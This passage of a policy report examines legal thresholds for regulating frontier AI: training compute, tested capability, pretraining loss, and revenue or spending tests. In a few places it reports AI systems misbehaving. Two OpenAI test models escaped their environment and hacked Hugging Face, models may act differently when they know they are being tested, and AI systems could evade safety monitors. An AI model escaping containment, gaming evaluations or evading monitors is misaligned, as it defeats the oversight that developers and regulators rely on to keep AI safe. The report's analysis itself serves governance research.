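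McCandlish also remarked that a 10²⁶ line had left an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, outside the law, but published accounts of the incident point to a different gap. In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI itself disclosed the break-in, then asked California to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation. The state said the hack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

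Under SB 53, a loss of control over a frontier model is a reportable incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The Hugging Face hack caused neither, so lowering the compute threshold to 10²⁵ operations would not by itself have made it reportable. McCandlish could be right that the models involved were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, but only OpenAI knows how much compute was used to train them.

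Kaplan gave no totals by model, and "most" allows for exceptions, which are probably the strongest models. On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026, *backslashN's Shortform*) called the news very bad for proposed international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters. Vladimir Nesov, who publishes estimates of training runs, replied that the statement is consistent with Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more than 10²⁶, and probably Opus 5.5 too. He thought it did mean that some Opus models used less than that.

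Nesov had earlier guessed 3 × 10²⁶ operations for the Opus 4 models, which is at least three times too high if he is now right that they were under the 10²⁶ threshold. One difficulty in estimating training compute is that a chip performs about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones, and Nvidia's newest chips perform over four times as many. An outsider who knows exactly which chips a company used, and for how long, can still be wrong by a factor of two or more without knowing the number format.

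He also roughly estimated how much the American threshold still covers. If Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10²⁶ operations and newer methods are three times as efficient, a developer would need 10²⁶ to match it today. By that estimate, the threshold is almost exactly the compute needed to match the best public model of a few months ago. After another year of progress at either rate in the table, the threshold would be far more than a developer needed to match that model.

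California is due to reconsider its definitions by 1 January 2027, and the statute directs the Department of Technology to keep the term "frontier model" applicable to models at the frontier. According to its page, the department would review only comments received before 1 June 2026. The public therefore commented six months before learning that frontier models could fall below the threshold.

### Hooker's 2024 criticism and what followed

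Sara Hooker, then head of the research lab Cohere For AI, argued in her July 2024 paper *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that compute thresholds were shortsighted. She wrote that the relationship between compute and risk was uncertain and changing quickly, and that counting training operations ignored the gains developers could make after training and during inference. She recommended thresholds that change as the field does, combined with other measures of risk.

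Hooker's argument was as much a forecast as an observation when she made it, since no model was publicly known to have crossed 10²⁶ operations. OpenAI released its first reasoning model two months later. DeepSeek's R1 and Anthropic's disclosure then provided the evidence she had lacked, and she has been proved right about inference and efficiency. Heim and Koessler, writing in the same year, had defended compute only as a first filter, to be followed by tests of the model. The American state laws don't follow that advice and, unlike the EU, have no procedure for covering a dangerous model below the threshold.

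Hooker's critics have some evidence too. Epoch AI still describes training compute as a useful proxy for capability, and Nesov thinks the largest training runs produced the strongest Claude models. Kaplan called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, but he meant all of a laboratory's compute, including the experiments that make the final run efficient, and the thresholds count little of it.

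### Whether developers stay just below the line

Nobody has shown that any developer stopped training early to stay under 10²⁵ or 10²⁶. The French model of firms at 49 employees suggests how strong the motive might be. Suppose each doubling of training compute adds the same commercial value. Let *K* be the cost of the run a developer would ideally choose, and *r* its size relative to the threshold. Stopping at the threshold then costs the developer

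*K* × (ln *r* − 1 + 1/*r*)

A developer whose ideal run is 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations would lose about $0.7 million by stopping at 10²⁶, and one whose ideal run is 1.2 × 10²⁶ would lose about $2.6 million. If the duties cost $2 million a year, only developers whose ideal run is up to about 17 percent above the threshold would therefore have a financial reason to stop there. The EU allows providers' estimates to be off by 30 percent, so measurement error could hide these cutbacks entirely. The incentive to stop would be stronger if a safety assessment delayed a release, and weaker for a company that is already a frontier developer because of another model.

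There are also too few models to test reliably for avoidance. Epoch AI expects about 30 above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027. Suppose a researcher finds twelve models within a factor of two of the line, nine below it and three above. If models were equally likely to fall on either side, a split at least that lopsided toward the lower side would occur about 7 percent of the time, so it would be weak evidence of avoidance. The same proportions among 120 models would almost never occur by chance. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts enough models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the end of 2028 for a rough test, if researchers could learn how much training compute each one used.

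Regulators mostly can't detect avoidance of compute thresholds. Economists could study French firms because almost every firm, above or below the headcount threshold, filed a tax return. Compute laws require notification or published reports only from developers above the threshold, so regulators know least about the models that matter most for detecting avoidance. Epoch AI's estimates don't fill the gap, because it infers many totals from test scores, and training efficiently would cause different errors in those estimates than deliberately training a smaller model.

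Even exact compute totals would not show whether a laboratory stayed below the 10²⁶ threshold to avoid obligations. A laboratory that trains a frontier model with 8 × 10²⁵ operations saves tens of millions of dollars compared with an older recipe, which is reason enough to do it. Avoidance would empty the range just above the threshold, between 1.0 and 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, but leave models at 2 × 10²⁶ unaffected. Efficiency gains would not create that gap, because they reduce the compute used for models of every size.

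A change in the threshold would better test whether developers limit training compute to avoid regulation. In Pakistan, the bunching in company profits moved when the tax rate changed. So far neither the EU nor any US state has changed its threshold. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Framework of January 2025 would have added export controls for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but the Trump administration abandoned it in May, before companies had to comply. Developers that sell in both Europe and America face thresholds that differ by a factor of ten, and clusters of models just below both would be hard to explain by efficiency.

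### Chips designed to fit under export limits

There is much clearer evidence of chip makers adjusting a technical quantity to fit a rule. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted sales to China of chips that met or exceeded both of two limits. The first was a processing performance of 4,800, which is roughly a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The second was a rate of 600 gigabytes a second for exchanging data with other chips. The rule covered Nvidia's A100, which had a processing performance of 312 × 16 = 4,992 and exchanged data at exactly 600 gigabytes a second.

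Within weeks Nvidia was selling the A800 in China, with the same processing performance and an exchange rate of 400. In 2023 it added the H800, a version of the much faster H100 with the exchange rate cut from 900 to 400. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s. Nvidia said openly that the A800 met the government's test and that customers could not reprogram it to exceed the limit.

In October 2023 the department dropped the data-exchange limit and controlled data-centre chips by processing performance and performance density (processing performance divided by the chip's area in square millimetres). The density limit was meant to stop buyers from combining many small, efficient chips. A chip needed a licence if its processing performance was at least 4,800, at least 2,400 with a density of at least 1.6, or at least 1,600 with a density of at least 3.2. Nvidia's next products for China fell just below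 these thresholds.

| Chip | Limit it had to stay under | Its value | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | Performance of 2,400 | 2,368 | 1.3% |
| L20 | Density of 3.2 | About 3.1 | About 2% |
| L2 | Performance of 1,600 | 1,544 | 3.5% |
| RTX 4090 D, a gaming card | Performance of 4,800 | About 4,700 | About 2% |

Nvidia's H20 chip had only 15 percent of the H100's processing performance, but it read memory faster, at about 4 terabytes a second compared with 3.35. Memory speed often limits how fast a chip can run a finished model, so the H20 was weak for training but strong for inference. Nvidia had reduced processing performance, which the export rule measured, and increased memory speed, which the rule did not cover. Similarly, a developer can keep training compute below a threshold and use more compute when the model answers.

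In December 2023 the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, warned companies that if they redesigned a chip around a cut-off, she would put it under export control the next day. The government did not require a licence for the H20 until April 2025, under a different president, and its criteria then included memory speed. It relented that July, and in January 2026 the department agreed to consider licences for much faster chips, with separate limits on processing performance and memory speed.

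Nvidia's chips were easier for regulators to check than a developer's models, because anyone could read a chip's specifications in a public data sheet and see how close it was to the limit. Even so, the government took about eleven months to close the first gap and eighteen to close the second.

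## Thresholds based on tested capability

Training compute leaves out much of what a developer gains from better methods, reinforcement learning or another developer's model. A law could avoid that problem by requiring tests of the finished model and imposing duties if the model can do something dangerous.

A capability trigger has four parts. The rule names an ability, such as helping a person with little scientific training to make a biological weapon. Testers choose tasks that should reveal the ability. They turn the results into a score, or experts judge them. If the model crosses the threshold, its developer must take a specific step, such as strengthening security around the weights before release.

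The hardest part of setting a threshold based on tested capability is choosing tasks that show whether a model has the ability in question. A model that correctly answers written questions about viruses may still be unable to guide a novice through a laboratory procedure. A model can also fail a hacking test only because the testers didn't give it the software a real attacker would have.

### Dangers that companies define for themselves

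The American state laws leave large developers to set capability thresholds in their own safety frameworks. SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with the framework it publishes, which gives the developer's thresholds legal force. The developer can change the framework, including its thresholds, but must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

These thresholds describe harm in words. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI rated a capability "High" if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm and "Critical" if it could open new ones. Deciding whether a model meets such a description takes judgement even after the tests are finished. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help someone make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, though it had not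 concluded that the model would. A rule that required stricter safeguards only after testers had proved the danger would have left Opus 4 under the lighter ones.

A threshold based on tested capability is closer than any other to the harm legislators care about, and it doesn't change when a competitor releases a better model. But each company writes its own, so the same model could trigger heavy obligations at one company and none at another.

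### One scale for many tests

A legislature that wanted one number for everybody could use a general capability index, such as Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses the method that Ho and colleagues used to estimate efficiency gains. Such an index has to combine scores that are not directly comparable, because developers test their models on different benchmarks and testers drop old benchmarks once most models score close to 100 percent.

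Item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams, deals with this by estimating the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each test together. For a model with ability *C* and a benchmark with difficulty *D*, the expected share of correct answers is

share correct = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

where *a* sets how sharply scores rise with ability. A model whose ability equals the difficulty of the test gets half the answers right.

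Suppose *a* is 1 and three invented models have taken two tests between them.

| Model | Test A | Test B | Estimated ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 50% | Not taken | 0 |
| Z | 73% | 27% | 1 |
| Y | Not taken | 50% | 2 |

Model Z took both tests, so its scores show how much harder B is. Its 73 percent on A puts it one unit above A's difficulty, and its 27 percent on B puts it one unit below B's difficulty, so B is two units harder. X scored 50 percent on A and Y scored 50 percent on B, so Y is two units more able than X, even though they never took the same test. Real scores never fit the formula perfectly, so a computer chooses all the abilities and difficulties together to bring the formula's predictions as close as possible to the known results.

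Epoch AI's capability index gives Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and OpenAI's GPT-5 150. xAI's Grok 3, the first model Epoch believes was trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, scores 138.7, and DeepSeek's R1 scores 139.3. R1 took roughly 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations, about a thirtieth of 10²⁶. A compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations separates the two models, but a threshold on the index would treat them alike.

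The index has problems as a legal threshold. Its scores have margins of error, ranging from 151.5 to 158.4 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, the highest-scoring model of 2025, and from 114.6 to 132.7 for the original GPT-4. Scores also depend on which tests are included. OpenAI's o3 scores 146.8 in one version of Epoch's tables, 147.1 in another, and 149 in Anthropic's internal version. With a threshold of 148, o3 would be exempt under Epoch's figures and covered under Anthropic's. Anthropic's version mixes public benchmarks with internal ones, according to notes titled *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, so outsiders can't recalculate it.

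A single score also averages abilities that matter very differently for safety. A model could raise its score by improving at school mathematics, or fall from the top ranks while being unusually good at breaking into computers.

A fixed threshold on the index would cover more models every year, as a fixed compute threshold does. Epoch AI reports that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking scored 145 in November 2025, five points below a threshold of 150, which is about four months of progress at that pace.

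### Definitions relative to the best models

Several definitions of the frontier compare a model with other models of its time, so they need no fixed score. Article 3(64) of the EU AI Act defines "high-impact capabilities" as those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. The Frontier Model Forum's 2023 definition is narrower as worded, since it covers large models that exceed the capabilities of the most advanced existing ones. Miles Brundage and colleagues proposed a wider definition in a January 2026 paper on outside audits of AI companies. It covers general-purpose models no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of tests.

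Epoch's scores for 2025 show how much a threshold's wording matters. Gemini 3 Pro led at the end of the year with 154.0. OpenAI's o1 had led a year earlier with 142.3, so a model had to reach 142.3 to be within a year of the frontier.

| Definition, read literally | Test on the index at the end of 2025 | Released models that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Exceeds the best existing model (Frontier Model Forum) | Higher than every earlier release | 1 |
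| Matches or exceeds the most advanced (EU) | 154.0 within the margin of error | 3 |
| No more than a year behind (Brundage and colleagues) | At least 142.3 | 26 |

The European Commission doesn't use this index and could reasonably read "the most advanced models" as a larger group, so its count could be higher than three. The 26 models came from seven developers, including DeepSeek and Moonshot. A limit of 750 employees would have exempted both.

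The margin of error matters most for models near the threshold. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 141.6, but its true score could plausibly be from 138.1 to 143.5. Under the one-year definition, a law that covered every model whose margin of error extended above the threshold would cover ten more models than a law that used the central estimate.

A relative definition, like a compute threshold tied to the largest run, keeps a regulator's workload manageable but can free a model from obligations just because a competitor improved. A one-year rule at least frees models slowly, giving defenders a year to prepare for what those models can do.

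### Pretraining loss

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist proposed measuring something more basic than test scores. A language model learns during pretraining by predicting the next token of a text, and its loss is the average surprise at the tokens that actually come next. If the model gave the correct token a probability *pᵢ* each time, then over *n* tokens

loss = −(1/*n*) × Σ ln *pᵢ*

Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 2 means the model's predictions are on average as uncertain as a choice between two equally likely tokens. A lower loss means better prediction, so a limit on loss would be a floor that developers agreed not to go below.

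OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that most methods in modern AI only harness intelligence that comes from training models to predict text, because a model that predicts text well also compresses it well. He published OpenAI's prediction losses back to GPT-3.5, accepting that this would help competitors. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the central proposal, which is that developers would agree on limits "based on perplexity and other measurements" and not cross them until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a set milestone. Pachocki expects new transformative abilities when the logarithm of perplexity falls to about 0.68 to 0.7, which is a perplexity of about 2 if he means natural logarithms.

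Kaplan replied on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve. He called loss an excellent research tool, partly because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Loss is also more practical than a test of abilities because a developer can watch it fall during a run and stop. It also reflects better training methods, which a count of operations misses. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, speaking personally, made this point in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026).

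*Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网, 2026) reports three drawbacks that Kaplan sees in basing a limit on pretraining loss. Loss does not measure what reinforcement learning adds, and a developer can very easily make it look worse. A limit on pretraining would also push laboratories towards reinforcement learning, which he considers riskier. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and it says there is evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

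*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives the numbers behind the first of these objections, combining OpenAI's published losses with Anthropic's version of the capabilities index.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was stronger by 12 points. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet scored 130, 133 and 140 despite nearly identical losses. Kaplan concludes that a model's loss tends to set a lower bound on its capability but no upper bound. For a safety law, this is worse than having only an upper bound, because a model with an unimpressive loss can still be dangerous.

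Developers could manipulate a threshold based on perplexity. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give the example of a model that never produces the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite because it gives zero probability to tokens that do occur, though it may be extremely capable otherwise. Any auditor would notice that trick. Larsen and colleagues worry more about subtler versions, and about changes that are hard to classify, such as a new training objective that happens to make next-token prediction worse. They propose that technical auditors read the training code and data, and train the model a little further to see whether it has hidden abilities.

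Losses from different companies are also hard to compare, because each company divides text into tokens in its own way. Suppose two equally good models each have a total surprise of 120 over the same 100 words. One company's software splits the words into 130 tokens and reports a loss of 0.92. The other splits them into 180 tokens and reports 0.67, which is already past the window that Pachocki expects to be transformative. Davidmanheim says Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a direct comparison would make Anthropic's models look closer to any limit. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove this particular problem, and Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily build a shared set of test texts.

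Pachocki himself noted that companies are hard to compare, that the limit ignores progress after pretraining, that loss is only weakly connected to specific dangers, and that loss has no known floor. Larsen and colleagues would still adopt the limit, because even an incomplete one would slow development and could be improved later. They also think today's pretrained models may already be good enough for further reinforcement learning to produce a superhuman AI researcher. If the models are good enough, a limit on loss alone would come too late to prevent this.

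Besides loss, Kaplan wants companies to track a score for the finished model such as the capabilities index, the model's ability to evade safety monitors, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

### How the tester's budget changes the score

The capability measured in a test depends on how long the testers let the model work. In *More compute, more capability*, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave the same models increasingly large token budgets and recorded which tasks they solved.

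Models solved about 8 percent of the institute's cybersecurity tasks only when they had at least 10 million tokens, and some tasks took up to 50 million. No model with less than 30 million tokens completed one simulated attack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on software engineering tests by about 25 percent. Extra tokens did not help on a set of health questions, where every model stopped improving within its usual budget, probably because it could not check its own answers.

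The institute also estimates a model's time horizon, here the length of task it completes 80 percent of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take. For the strongest models on narrow cybersecurity tasks, the estimate was about 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million. If a law imposed duties on any model with a horizon above 8 hours, these models would be covered only if tested with the larger budget.

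The gap widens with each generation, since newer models gain more from extra tokens. Among models released over the past year, the frontier's horizon rose about 60 percent more steeply when AISI measured it with the larger budget. A regulator that kept an old budget would therefore underestimate the newest models most. AISI addresses this by reporting a curve of results against budget and looking for the point at which more tokens no longer help.

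The institute found that agents also need far more tokens for longer tasks, using thousands for a task that takes a human one minute, millions for an hour-long task, and billions for a week-long one. Attempting each of its 78 narrow cybersecurity tasks once, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt, would use up to 3.9 billion tokens. At a hypothetical $10 per million tokens, that would cost $39,000. Ten attempts at each task would cost $390,000, about 0.3 percent of the $139 million cost of a training run of 10²⁶ operations. Paying the specialists who write the tasks and read the results probably costs more, and some of the relevant tests for biological weapons need laboratories and volunteers.

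Testing also comes after training, when the weights already exist and could be stolen. OpenAI's two models broke into Hugging Face during internal testing, so a duty that began only after the results would have come too late for that incident. Developers can test partly trained versions, but those tests will miss any ability that appears in the last stage of reinforcement learning.

### Testing with an interest in a low score

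A developer that runs its own tests for dangerous abilities has a reason to prefer a low score, which spares it the duties. Making only a weak effort to draw out what a model can do is like a French firm declaring 49 employees when it has 53, except that the developer may not need to state a false figure. It can honestly report the two-hour result from a test with 2.5 million tokens and never pay for the test that would produce the 14-hour result.

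Weak capability testing is harder to detect than under-reported staff numbers. Researchers in France could compare tax forms with payroll records, but there is no second record of how a model would have performed with more thorough testing. Outsiders also can't easily tell whether weak testing was deliberate, since a tester who runs out of time and one who doesn't want to find a capability both produce a low score.

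When safety duties depend on a general capability index, developers have a motive to hold their scores down. The risk of losing sales partly offsets this motive, because companies advertise their scores and customers use them to choose models. That risk is absent for a model that the company uses only internally, and it is weak for tests of dangerous abilities, because high scores on those tests do little to attract customers.

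The usual reply is to have someone else run the tests. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, is funded by donations and takes no payment from the companies it tests, though they give it access and free tokens. But an independent tester can test only the models it is allowed to use, and a company may keep its strongest model for internal use. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to embed evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists "employee-like access" for embedded evaluators among the principles that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants in legislation.

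Penalties for false statements only partly address weak testing. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but excuses those made in good faith that are reasonable in the circumstances. A developer that reported a 2-hour horizon without mentioning the test's small budget might be misleading the public, but if it reported both, its statement would be true even though the test was weak. A duty to disclose the budget, tools and number of attempts would at least let outsiders see how hard the developer had tried.

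The model may also contribute to a low score. Pachocki expects models to become more aware of being tested, and a model that behaves differently under test could produce misleading results even for an honest developer or an independent tester.

### Anthropic's threshold for research speed

Some dangers have no test battery. Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the version that took effect in July 2026 sets two conditions for this threshold. Anthropic must observe or expect capabilities to be improving twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and the speed-up must be plausibly attributable to AI doing the research rather than to more chips or other inputs.

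Both conditions leave room for judgement. Suppose an index rose by 12 points a year before AI helped much, and the newest model scores 20 points higher than the best model from ten months earlier. That is 24 points a year, twice the old rate. If the right baseline is 14 points, the ratio falls to 1.7 and the company hasn't met the condition. The ratio also falls to 1.7 if the newest score is 3 points too high, which is an ordinary error for these indices.

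In its prospectus, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Days later, on 5 November, METR published an assessment based on about 11 weeks of Anthropic's internal data and interviews with its staff. METR's main estimate was that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with the help of AI (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, read it alongside the policy and concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

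Outsiders can't check this properly. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and METR says researchers at both organisations remain significantly uncertain about it.

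The strongest doubt is whether AI agents caused Anthropic's acceleration. nostalgebraist observes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024) that OpenAI's progress on the index roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and that Anthropic's did the same only in late 2025. If each company doubled its speed once, Anthropic may simply have started large-scale reinforcement learning later. Nobody in 2024 attributed OpenAI's acceleration to AI agents, because the agents of the time weren't good enough.

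OpenAI's loss curve is some evidence against this reading. It began falling much faster in early 2026, well after the company's first reasoning models, so OpenAI seems to have sped up twice, though larger training runs may explain part of the later gain. A one-off change in method should speed up progress once, while AI that improves its own successors should keep speeding it up. Another year of scores would help distinguish these explanations, but a safety threshold would be of little use if applying it meant waiting that long. According to Faisal, Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by six weeks in late November, citing concerns about self-improvement.

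### The case for a federal definition, and the appeal of counting

The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to replace the compute threshold with a definition based on capability. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation would consult companies, identify the abilities relevant to catastrophic risk, and update the definition as technology advances. The Center for Data Innovation's main argument is that, under a compute threshold, a model distilled or cut down from a larger one may escape rules that apply to another model with the same abilities. A single federal definition would also stop the states' definitions from diverging.

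The proposal would cover a small team with a dangerous model, which headcount and compute thresholds can both miss. It leaves open which tests the agency would use, how hard the testers would have to try and what would happen when the results were unclear. An agency could settle these questions, but companies would dispute each one, and a new government could change the answers.

Legislators have practical reasons to prefer a numerical threshold. A company can work out before it trains a model whether it will pass 10²⁶ operations, and nobody needs expert evidence to compare a figure with a limit. A capability threshold is also circular, since a developer must test its model to learn whether the law covers it, and testing is itself one of the main burdens. Most supporters of capability tests therefore want compute as a first filter. Regulators would also need testers, and tests of weapons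 knowledge have to stay partly secret, which makes it harder for a company to prepare for them or challenge the result.

A capability threshold is also awkward to apply to people who modify existing models. If the threshold on the index were 140, anyone who fine-tuned Kimi K2 Thinking into a customer-service assistant would have a model above it, even though the dangerous abilities came from Moonshot's original model. A rule could cover only those who add a dangerous ability, but that would require testing the model before and after the change. Such testing is reasonable for a company like Cursor, which did three quarters of the computation behind its model. The s1 team, however, spent perhaps $20 on training. Even at a tenth of the token price assumed above, running the 78 cybersecurity tasks once would cost about 200 times as much.

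## Thresholds based on revenue and research spending

Testing a model for dangerous abilities is expensive, and companies can dispute the results, whereas their revenue already appears in their accounts. The three state laws use training compute to determine which developers have duties, and their finances to determine how heavy those duties are.

### What the $500 million test counts

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a "large" frontier developer as one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenues in the preceding calendar year. Because the act does not limit this to income from AI, a retailer with $50 billion in sales that trained a frontier model would be a large developer even if the model earned nothing.

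An affiliate is anyone who controls the developer, is under its control, or shares a controlling owner with it. Alphabet's advertising revenue therefore counts toward Google DeepMind's total. A minority investor's revenue counts only if the investor controls the developer.

Measuring revenue over the preceding calendar year delays the heavier duties. A laboratory that starts selling in January 2027 and earns $2 billion by December has only the lighter duties until 1 January 2028. Its transparency report must give the company's website, a way to contact it, the model's release date, languages, output types and intended uses, and any restrictions on use. Only large developers must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and the results.

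Legislators used a financial threshold to match developers' duties to their resources. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written for the bill's final hearing, explains that the two tiers put the stricter duties on "better-resourced" developers. An earlier version of the bill set the threshold at $100 million, and the sponsors raised it to $500 million to address opponents' concerns. They also dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030.

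### Why New York gave up its cost test

New York's legislature first defined a large developer by its spending on computation. According to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a developer had to have spent more than $100 million in total and more than $5 million on at least one frontier model.

Governor Hochul objected in her approval message that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity" (Berman and Oberfield, *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI*, 2025). The agreed amendments copied California's revenue test. Tech:NYC (2025), which represents New York's technology industry, welcomed the change because companies would face similar rules in both states. The amendments also cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely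 with California*.

The change exempted some developers from the heavier duties. City & State (2025) pointed out that many AI developers raise millions or billions from investors while earning little or nothing, and that Chinese companies generally have lower revenue. A cost test would have covered both groups.

The cost test had its own weakness, because it would have covered fewer developers as chips became cheaper. At the prices assumed earlier, a run of 10²⁶ operations costs about $139 million, so nearly any company that trained a frontier model from scratch would have spent more than $100 million. If the price of computation fell by 30 percent, the same run would cost $97 million, and a developer that trained only one such model would be exempt.

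### The investors' case for revenue

Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), which benefits when a law exempts the start-ups it invests in, has made a detailed argument for revenue thresholds. Guido Appenzeller, an investing partner there, and Matt Perault, its head of AI policy, begin by arguing that costs are hard to attribute. If one developer spends $10 million fine-tuning a model with material that cost another developer $40 million to produce, it is unclear whether the model cost $10 million or $50 million.

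They also argue that spending is a poor measure of a company's size. In *What Counts as an AI Startup?*, an interview a16z published, Appenzeller describes start-ups of about seven people, most with doctorates in computer science, that spend much of their investors' money on computation. Some of a16z's start-ups spent $100 million on training in their first year. He says writing an impact report would be a major burden for such a team.

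They see revenue as evidence that a product is on the market and in use, which is when they think regulation makes most sense. A company with half a billion dollars in revenue usually has lawyers and accountants already. Revenue thresholds also go out of date more slowly than compute thresholds. At 3 percent inflation, $500 million in ten years would be worth about $372 million in today's money, whereas Appenzeller estimates that AI chips have become a thousand times faster over the past decade.

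Appenzeller and Perault criticise a Colorado proposal for setting its revenue threshold too low, at $5 million. As possible models, they mention the $550 billion cutoff in a federal competition bill and the $100 billion revenue threshold in a Texas proposal. Both are far too high for a safety law. Anthropic has about 5,300 employees and, according to EconoTimes, revenue of more than $6.6 million per employee, or about $35 billion in total. A $100 billion threshold would therefore exempt one of the companies with the most capable models in the world.

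#### A strong model and little revenue

A laboratory can train a dangerous model long before it earns much revenue. The Information reported that OpenAI had revenue of about $28 million in 2022. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, a $500 million threshold applied to the previous year's revenue would have classed the company as a small developer, unless regulators had decided that Microsoft controlled it.

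Revenue is also an imperfect guide to whether a company can afford to comply. A laboratory with $3 billion from investors and no sales can easily pay an auditor. A company that resells access to other firms' models might take in $600 million but pay $570 million of it to its suppliers, leaving much less to spend on compliance. If the reseller also trained a frontier model, the state laws would put it in the higher tier, but they would not put the laboratory there.

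#### Open weights

Revenue tracks paid use, so it misses most of the use of an open-weight model. People who download the weights pay the developer nothing, and when a cloud company hosts the model, customers pay the cloud company, so a developer could have millions of users and almost no revenue.

The affiliate rule solves part of this problem. Meta gave away its Llama models, but its advertising revenue would put it far above $500 million. But an independent laboratory such as Arcee has no parent company whose revenue would count. Such developers can release weights that nobody can recall, and they are the most likely to stay in the lighter tier under a revenue test.

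#### Tens of people and half a billion dollars

Appenzeller and Perault raise the opposite concern, citing an unnamed company with "tens of people" that reached an annual run rate of $500 million after selling its product for about 15 months. Perault says California's law would put it in the same category as Google and Microsoft.

That is true only if the company has also trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations.

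A run rate also differs from a year's revenue because it is the latest month's sales multiplied by twelve. Suppose the company began selling in January and its run rate rose steadily to $500 million by the end of the fifteenth month. Its revenue would be about $200 million in its first calendar year and, if growth continued at the same pace, $600 million in its second. The heavier duties would begin in January of the third year, nine months after the company reached the $500 million run rate.

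By then, a hypothetical $2 million in yearly compliance costs would be a third of a percent of its revenue. Perault acknowledges that some legislators would want to cover such a company, since it could afford to hire a general counsel and outside firms. A company with fifty staff would struggle to find people to do the work under any trigger, but it could pay for help. Revenue is therefore a better measure than headcount of whether a company can afford the duties, though it is a poor measure of how dangerous the company's model is.

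### Regulating the company by what it spends

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 2025) proposes regulating large AI developers as companies, based on their research spending. Its sample text covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on covered AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Covered work means developing or training models on broad data, with the aim of giving them reasoning abilities comparable to a typical person's. Ball and Ramakrishnan offer the text as an illustration and say that legislators could change the amount or count only spending on computation.

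Ball and Ramakrishnan think that training compute will become harder to define. If a model keeps learning after its release, a regulator would have to decide whether all the computation used to run it counts as training. If a covered model discovers a more efficient design, and its developer uses that design to train a new model below the threshold, the regulator would have to decide whether the new model is also covered. A threshold based on annual spending would avoid both decisions.

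They argue that much of the danger also comes from how a company behaves, which is not a property of any model. A developer could let a foreign government steal a valuable training method, fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems, or quietly abolish an internal safety committee. Risks can also come from combinations of models, for example if a developer has one that is a skilled autonomous agent and a weaker one that knows unpublished details about pathogens.

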